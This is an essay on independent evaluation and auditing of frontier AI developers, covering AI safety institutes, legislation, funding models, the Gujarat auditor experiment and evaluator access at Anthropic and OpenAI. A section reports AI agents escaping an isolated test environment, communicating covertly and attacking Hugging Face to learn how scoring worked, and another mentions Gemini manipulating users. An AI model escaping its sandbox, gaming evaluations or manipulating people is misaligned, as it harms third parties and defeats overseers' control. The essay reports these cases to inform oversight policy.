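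Hogarth started with funding but few experts. He wrote in his first progress report that the department hosting the taskforce employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited from universities and AI companies, offering far more than ordinary civil service pay. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director, and Jade Leung left OpenAI to become chief technology officer. The institute was therefore hiring from the same small pool as METR, and had similar personal ties to manage.

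Getting access to models took longer. In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models, but the promise was not legally binding. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Later that year, the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

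The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency with no power to regulate AI companies. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had set aside for its taskforce. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety that April. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let it test major new models before and after release.

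Both institutes changed focus when their governments' priorities changed. In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented it as the industry's main point of contact in government. A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on developers' money, but the government can change what it looks for.

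In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written that month, argues that the scheme worked in practice as a licensing system, given that month's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. An implied threat may well get the government more access than a request would, but developers can't prepare for an evaluation without knowing what they need to do to pass.

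The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. A written duty to submit models would help, but the review concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

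### The Maloney Act and FINRA

FINRA, which Hassabis and others cite as a model for AI, draws its strength from law as much as from its members. In 1934, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversaw the stock exchanges. Thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges, and the SEC had too few staff to supervise them all. Investment bankers had briefly worked under an official industry code, until the Supreme Court struck down the law behind such codes in 1935. Some of the bankers kept a committee going, hoping for a replacement.

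The Maloney Act of 1938 let securities dealers form an association and register it with the SEC. To register, the association had to show that it could enforce its rules on its members, would represent them fairly and would discipline them by a fair procedure. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

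The Act didn't force any dealer to join, but it let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers normally gave each other. A dealer who stayed out had to pay the same price as the public, which made it hard to earn a living by reselling. In 1983, Congress required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

Without permission from Congress, the discount rule might have looked like the boycott alleged in *Radiant Burners*. The SEC's supervision also gave the association some protection from antitrust law. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that some restrictions on selling mutual funds were immune from antitrust claims because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. Developers who want the authority to offer similarly strong benefits would probably need a regulator with similar control.

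The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it can rewrite the rules itself. A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also censure FINRA or revoke its registration. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, compared the government's role in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

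The SEC had to use some of this power in the 1990s. Two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market the association owned, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996, the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The association had members, money and legal powers, but it acted against an important group of its own members only after outside researchers and a public regulator forced it to.

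Courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. If Congress gave an AI authority the power to keep models off the market, it would probably have to let a public agency review each refusal.

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September had no such agency overseeing it. CAISI tests models, but it has no power to register an industry body, hear appeals from developers that fail that body's tests, or remove a criterion that favours its founders. A law modelled on the Maloney Act would have to give an agency these powers.

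### California's two laws

A government can license or recognise private auditors directly, without involving the industry. Fathom's campaign for this approach in California failed in 2025 but won a weaker law, SB 813, a year later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, a related law on AI auditors.

Amendments greatly weakened SB 813. In an earlier version, recorded in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version dropped this presumption and created a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written a minimum standard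 for obeying the law and a more demanding one for safety. Amendments in August removed the commission and both standards.

The final law, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also decide when to suspend an organisation or withdraw its status, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. A developer may pay its assessor at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

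Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If somebody later sues over harm, an audit that follows a recognised standard will count as relevant evidence, but it won't decide the case. That is a much smaller benefit than the presumption in the earlier version, so developers have less reason to pay for an audit, but victims keep more of their rights.

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency estimated that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

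Sen. McNerney's office calls SB 813, which he wrote, the first law of its kind in the country. Virginia could also claim to be first, since its governor approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California was approving auditors before deciding which AI systems needed an audit or what the audit should examine. It also pointed out that the bill doesn't require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work or accreditation, although customers and courts may take the state's approval as a sign of quality. These are fair criticisms of the text,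 but the agency can still include such conditions in its criteria. The Alliance prefers companies to assess their own systems rather than hire outside auditors, so it would probably have opposed a stricter bill too.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed making audits compulsory. A group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee.

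As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by computing power, revenue and spending, not by what their models can do. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer of such models has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

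Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no government licence, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

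This audit would check whether a developer keeps its promises, which is much easier than judging whether the promises are good enough. A developer could therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less. To prevent this, the bill would have the government set minimum requirements for the plans.

Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

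The bill calls precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer can measure how often a safeguard fails, but it is less clear why a private auditor should decide how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of mass deaths. The licensing agency would presumably have to turn this test into criteria that two verifiers could apply in the same way.

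DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that would have put CAISI's director in charge of licensing verifiers. The July bill would give the job to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days to write the rules. Verifiers would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. If a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, they would lose their licence unless they had reported the problem and recommended a good enough fix.

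This rule gives verifiers a strong reason not to please their clients. It also gives them a reason to list every conceivable weakness, so that they can later show they warned about the one that mattered. Officials reading a list of 200 recommendations might then struggle to tell which were urgent.

A developer that broke the audit rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could order the model suspended. Breaking that order could cost up to $10 million a day. The first order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court.

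The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party auditing. According to the summary, the ban targets frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If it took effect before the federal audits began, developers could go a year or more without state or federal auditors checking them.

### The European code of practice

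The European Union's AI Act comes with a code of practice that asks developers to use outside evaluators. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. They choose the evaluators themselves, but the evaluators must have expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security. Signatories can skip independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

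Developers can also go without a qualified evaluator if they looked early and couldn't find one, for example after advertising for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from halting a release, but a developer could exploit it by offering unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. It would be harder to abuse if an independent body decided whether the search had been serious.

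The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a developer that ignored the code's terms on evaluators could still try to show that it met its legal duties another way.

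### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

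Each company promised four layers of checks. It would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring worked. An outside "auditor or evaluator" would then do its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

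The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods to use, or whether anybody will publish the results. The accord also names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties. The libertarian Cato Institute considers it an advantage that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, because the arrangement can adapt as the technology changes. That freedom would be easier to defend if outsiders could read the audit reports and compare auditors' work.

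Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission might still punish a company that broke its public promise. That would be difficult if the company had promised only "robust" controls, since the commission would have to prove that the controls fell short without a definition of "robust". It could check much more easily whether a company had hired an auditor by a promised date.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

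Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards it will presumably use, and possibly before the committee it reports to has met. An early start could let auditors help write better standards, but they might later hesitate to criticise those standards.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed. Under the September text, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work, but according to the White House's December statement, the auditor will "monitor model safety". A firm could assess controls by inspecting procedures and records, but it would need to understand the models themselves to monitor their safety. The companies should settle which job they want done before signing contracts, because a firm that is good at one may be poor at the other.

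The table compares the main arrangements. It lists the bill as introduced, and Congress may change it.

| Arrangement | Who must be checked | Who approves the checkers | When it starts | Penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None for going unaudited |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | Nobody; the developer chooses a competent auditor | Within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
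| FRONTIER Act, assessment of adequacy | Very large developers | The under secretary for AI security | Within a year of the first suitable licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, with exceptions | Nobody; the developer follows the code's criteria | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | For breaking the Act, up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
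| White House accord | The six signatories | Nobody; each company chooses | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None stated |

### Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests

Three days before the December meeting, Amodei (2026) published an outline for a law that would go further than the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and progress no faster than safety allows.

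Under this proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would also have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. In some circumstances, the government could block a model's training or release. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had already asked Congress in June to require independent testing and give the government power to block releases.

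Amodei's wording allows CAISI to do the tests at first and private bodies to take over some later. It would also suit the authority that Anthropic is planning with Google and OpenAI, if that authority or the auditors it certifies could get a licence. The founders would then have helped to set up both the testers and the demand for tests, which is a good reason for somebody they don't fund to decide who gets a licence.

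He wants states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas, which conflicts with the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules. He also writes that obeying the new rules should not by itself free a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. By contrast, *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, proposes protecting a developer from liability under state law for a particular kind of risk if CAISI finds that its model meets the industry's best practice.

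Liccardo's plan needs this reward because developers could otherwise ignore the plan, whereas Amodei's tests would be compulsory. Compulsory tests are better for victims because they cover reluctant developers without taking away anyone's right to sue. But a majority in Congress would have to vote for them, and some powerful companies dislike the requirement.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of the proposal on its own. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps slow Anthropic down, but its choice of 14 days rather than 60 shows how far it will go while its rivals don't have to do the same.

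On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He writes that the leading developers already test their models and use outside testers, but nothing has to happen if the results are bad. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it takes more seriously. If a developer that campaigns for regulation does this, legislators should expect others to do the same. An auditor would need to see both the policy staff follow and the one written for the regulator.

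Some politicians think no testing regime would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would still need someone competent to judge which models it covered.

### Should the mandate or the auditors come first?

A law can give auditors customers and access immediately, but it can't give them experience. Legislators who wait for experienced auditors may wait a long time, because few people will build an audit firm for clients who don't have to hire one. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this case for the FRONTIER Act. It argues that METR, Apollo and Transluce survive on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensed verification would draw money and talent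 into the field.

Auditors may already be at work before a government requires audits. When Congress required audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already used outside auditors.

The European Union had more trouble with medical devices. In 2017, it required the private firms that certify devices to apply again for official approval under stricter rules. Too few gained approval in time to handle all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed its deadlines to as late as 2028 so that hospitals would not lose equipment they relied on. A government would find it at least as hard to withdraw the country's leading AI models because auditors had a waiting list, so it would probably postpone the audits or approve weaker auditors.

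The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by delaying the duty to hire a licensed verifier until one year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and a verifier qualified at once, very large developers would have about 18 months from enactment to hire one. Fathom supports this model, in which licensed verifiers compete with each other.

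But licensing a single verifier would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. If that verifier could take only one client, the other developers would depend on more verifiers qualifying within the year. The duty would never begin if no verifier qualified. It would be safer to start the countdown once licensed verifiers had enough capacity for all the developers covered, and to set a fixed date after which the government would do any assessments that verifiers could not.

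There are few enough developers for government assessment to be realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that having government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also calls CAISI an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Sending as many to each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people, although each team would examine only one kind of risk. Teams of 20, like INPO's inspection teams, would take 120. That is a lot for today's evaluators, but a government willing to pay competitive salaries could hire that many.

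A mandate can therefore come before a mature auditing profession, provided it requires the easier work first. Accounting and security firms could soon check whether developers follow their own published plans, with help from specialists on the models, while CAISI and the existing evaluators test the most dangerous abilities. Judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate is harder, and the law could add that requirement once different assessors reach similar conclusions about the same developer. Without that condition, firms might be licensed for completing the application correctly, without evidence that their judgements are reliable.

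California's approach of recognising auditors without requiring audits carries less risk of a bottleneck, but the auditors it approves may find few frontier clients. The White House accord gives auditors six clients but no agreed qualifications. It would be better to combine the two, for example by having the accord's signatories agree to use only auditors that meet California's criteria. But those criteria may not exist until 2028, so the first contracts will have to be signed without them.

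The auditors hired this December could still become the experienced firms that a later law needs. Legislators could judge their work only if the companies published each audit's scope, the access they gave the auditor and the main findings. The accord requires none of this, but any signatory could write it into its auditor's contract.

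## Money and access for the first evaluations

The six companies that signed the White House accord have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and each contract must specify who pays, what the auditor can see and what the public can read. A new evaluation or audit body has little bargaining power over these terms. Before release, a frontier model runs only on its developer's computers. The developer also holds the training records and the logs of anything the model did wrong, and employs most of the people who can explain them.

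Evaluators can depend on developers even for computing power. METR now gets free access to developers' models, and if developers started charging for it, METR would presumably have to raise much more from donors or do fewer tests.

### Four ways to pay

Developers' money can build an evaluator quickly. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by asking the public which of two answers they prefer, announced that it had launched its first paid evaluation service in September 2025 and that customers were spending at a rate of over $30 million a year by December. Its customers are AI labs and other companies, and it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. Developers can tolerate fourth place in a popularity ranking, but they would put much more pressure on an auditor whose report could delay a product.

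OpenAI has compensated outside testers with money or subsidised computing power. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, and that it reviews drafts only to keep out confidential or risky information. This rules out paying for a particular result, but OpenAI can still give the next contract to a more agreeable tester. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

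METR has shown that philanthropy can support a serious evaluator. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that donors had committed about $38 million to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. Its supporters now include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. With this many supporters, METR can probably risk displeasing one of them.

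METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. Barnes once wrote that it was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from AI company employees. She also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment somewhat, because AI companies were offering such high pay. More recently, she said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More funding can't quickly fix this shortage, because researchers take years to train.

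A government that funds evaluation work also has a use for the results. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models. Under the contract, METR advises the office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. But governments don't always pay for the help they need. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says that the office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards and that nonprofits have stepped in. It describes a grant of $500,000 to FAR.AI, which is developing tests of manipulation for the office, and one of $200,000 to Apart Research for similar work.

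FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Donor-funded work can therefore change a developer's behaviour, at least when outsiders can see the problem in a model they can use.

The pooled levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose would raise far more. At the top of their estimate, a single developer's contribution would be nearly three times METR's share of the 2024 donation. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the pool by expanding its fund for safety research. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to stop working with it after a set period, and would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

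A voluntary levy would still leave the fund dependent on companies that could stop contributing after a bad report. A levy required by law would solve this problem. With either kind, the company would no longer choose its own assessor, and there is unusually good evidence that who makes this choice matters.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when industrial plants can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, for about a day each, to measure air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

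In practice, a plant could look for an auditor who would give it a favourable report, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

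The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor from a central pool raised for the study, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that someone might check their readings, but not which ones.

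In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They scored each auditor on the gap between its readings and the colleges' readings, averaged over six water and three air pollutants. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left average pay unchanged.

To compare the two systems, the researchers sent the colleges to plants in both groups towards the end of the second year. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, and 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report, and the pollution readings they reported were 50 to 70 per cent higher.

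Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

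Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't measure their separate effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business despite the checks. An auditor paid less than the cost of the measurements could not afford to take them, however independent it was.

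### What carries over to AI

The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is the most encouraging result for AI. If changing who chooses and pays auditors makes the same people more truthful, a new body doesn't have to find staff with no ties to the industry. It can make evaluations much more truthful by preventing developers from choosing who gets the next job.

Repeat checks should also work for many AI tests. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, without telling the first evaluator which ones. If the tests were automated, this would add much less than a fifth to the cost, since designing a test is often the expensive part.

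Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder. Wastewater labs measure the amount of a pollutant against a legal limit, but two careful AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model tried to deceive someone or made a mistake, and there is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive people. If evaluators earned more for matching each other's judgements, they might learn to give the conventional answer. A fund could sensibly reward accurate reporting of measurable results, such as how many dangerous actions a monitor missed, and leave judgements about overall risk out of the payment formula.

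Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted the work than the new system could use. For some AI risks, only two or three groups may be able to do the job. Developers will also want to vet anyone who sees their secrets. A fund could let a developer reject one assessor from a short list, then choose at random from the rest. The developer could then exclude an unsuitable assessor but not pick the one it prefers.

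The biggest difference is that Gujarat already had a regulator with the power to close a plant. Even if every plant under the new system had filed an audit, a year's fees would have come to only about $210,000, but the reform relied on an expensive public system of inspections and penalties. Without any penalties, honest auditors might have produced accurate reports about plants that went on polluting. Even if an AI fund made its assessors perfectly independent, it could have the same problem as Plumbline, whose findings nobody had to act on.

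Even with those penalties, about 30 per cent of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year. Some claimed the rules didn't apply to them. Drafters of an AI audit law should expect similar claims and decide in advance who will judge them.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

METR needed OpenAI's help to investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because most of the evidence of what OpenAI's agents did and why was in OpenAI's records. Business Standard reports that the agents had escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and attacked Hugging Face for several days.

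METR investigated with Redwood Research and published its report in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in, but it could hardly have worked out this motive without the agents' messages and reasoning.

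METR's funding policy did not allow it to charge OpenAI for the work. It had no legal right to the records, so it depended on OpenAI's agreement and on employees such as Tomek Korbak, its technical point of contact. OpenAI probably had more reason than usual to agree, because the attack was already public and few people would have believed an account written entirely by the company responsible. A new body may therefore get its best access just after an accident, when the developer needs someone else to vouch for its account.

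That advantage doesn't last. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that METR later proposed examining OpenAI's internal incidents more widely and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR look for bad behaviour in one large training run, but noted that this was narrower than the survey METR had outlined.

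Publication has been as hard to negotiate as access. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They feared the findings would leak trade secrets. This is difficult even if everybody is honest, because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and essential for judging a model's risks. For example, a new training method may be the reason a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

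### From swapped tests to desks inside the company

Access was much more limited a few years ago. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Barnes's team would have needed to test the final version of GPT-4 and fine-tune the model itself to judge its risks reliably. OpenAI has since given outsiders early versions of several models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessments of GPT-5 that covered deception, hacking, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work.

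In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and switched off some of its models' safeguards for the other. All the models had already been released, so neither company could use the results to stop a dangerous release. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but when each company tests the other's models, both may soften their criticism.

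METR was moving towards assessing whole companies, and in early 2026 it assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR also argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

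On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

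Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees. Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic plans three levels of access. SecureBio is on the lowest level, where evaluators do a narrow job and need permission to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level will see more and won't need permission to publish.

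Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the researchers' use of company desks and laptops, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than almost anyone, but using Anthropic's laptops and computing power makes it harder for METR to be operationally independent.

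METR's first major report under such access shows that an evaluator can learn a lot while the public may see little of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's public pledge. According to a German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access to internal data, including training measurements, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

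METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasoned that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible for a report about what makes AI research faster, and a safety evaluator should not want to help everyone speed up. But much of the missing evidence could reasonably be read in several ways, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

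METR was at least able to say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know which parts of the report they have to take on trust. If Anthropic had also been able to hide that it had removed anything, readers might have assumed the remaining evidence was complete.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own programme. It said assessors would, depending on the job, get some of the internal resources its researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on thezvi.

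Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will publish two reports, one on what is rewarded in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and say how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also limits how Apollo can use what employees say.

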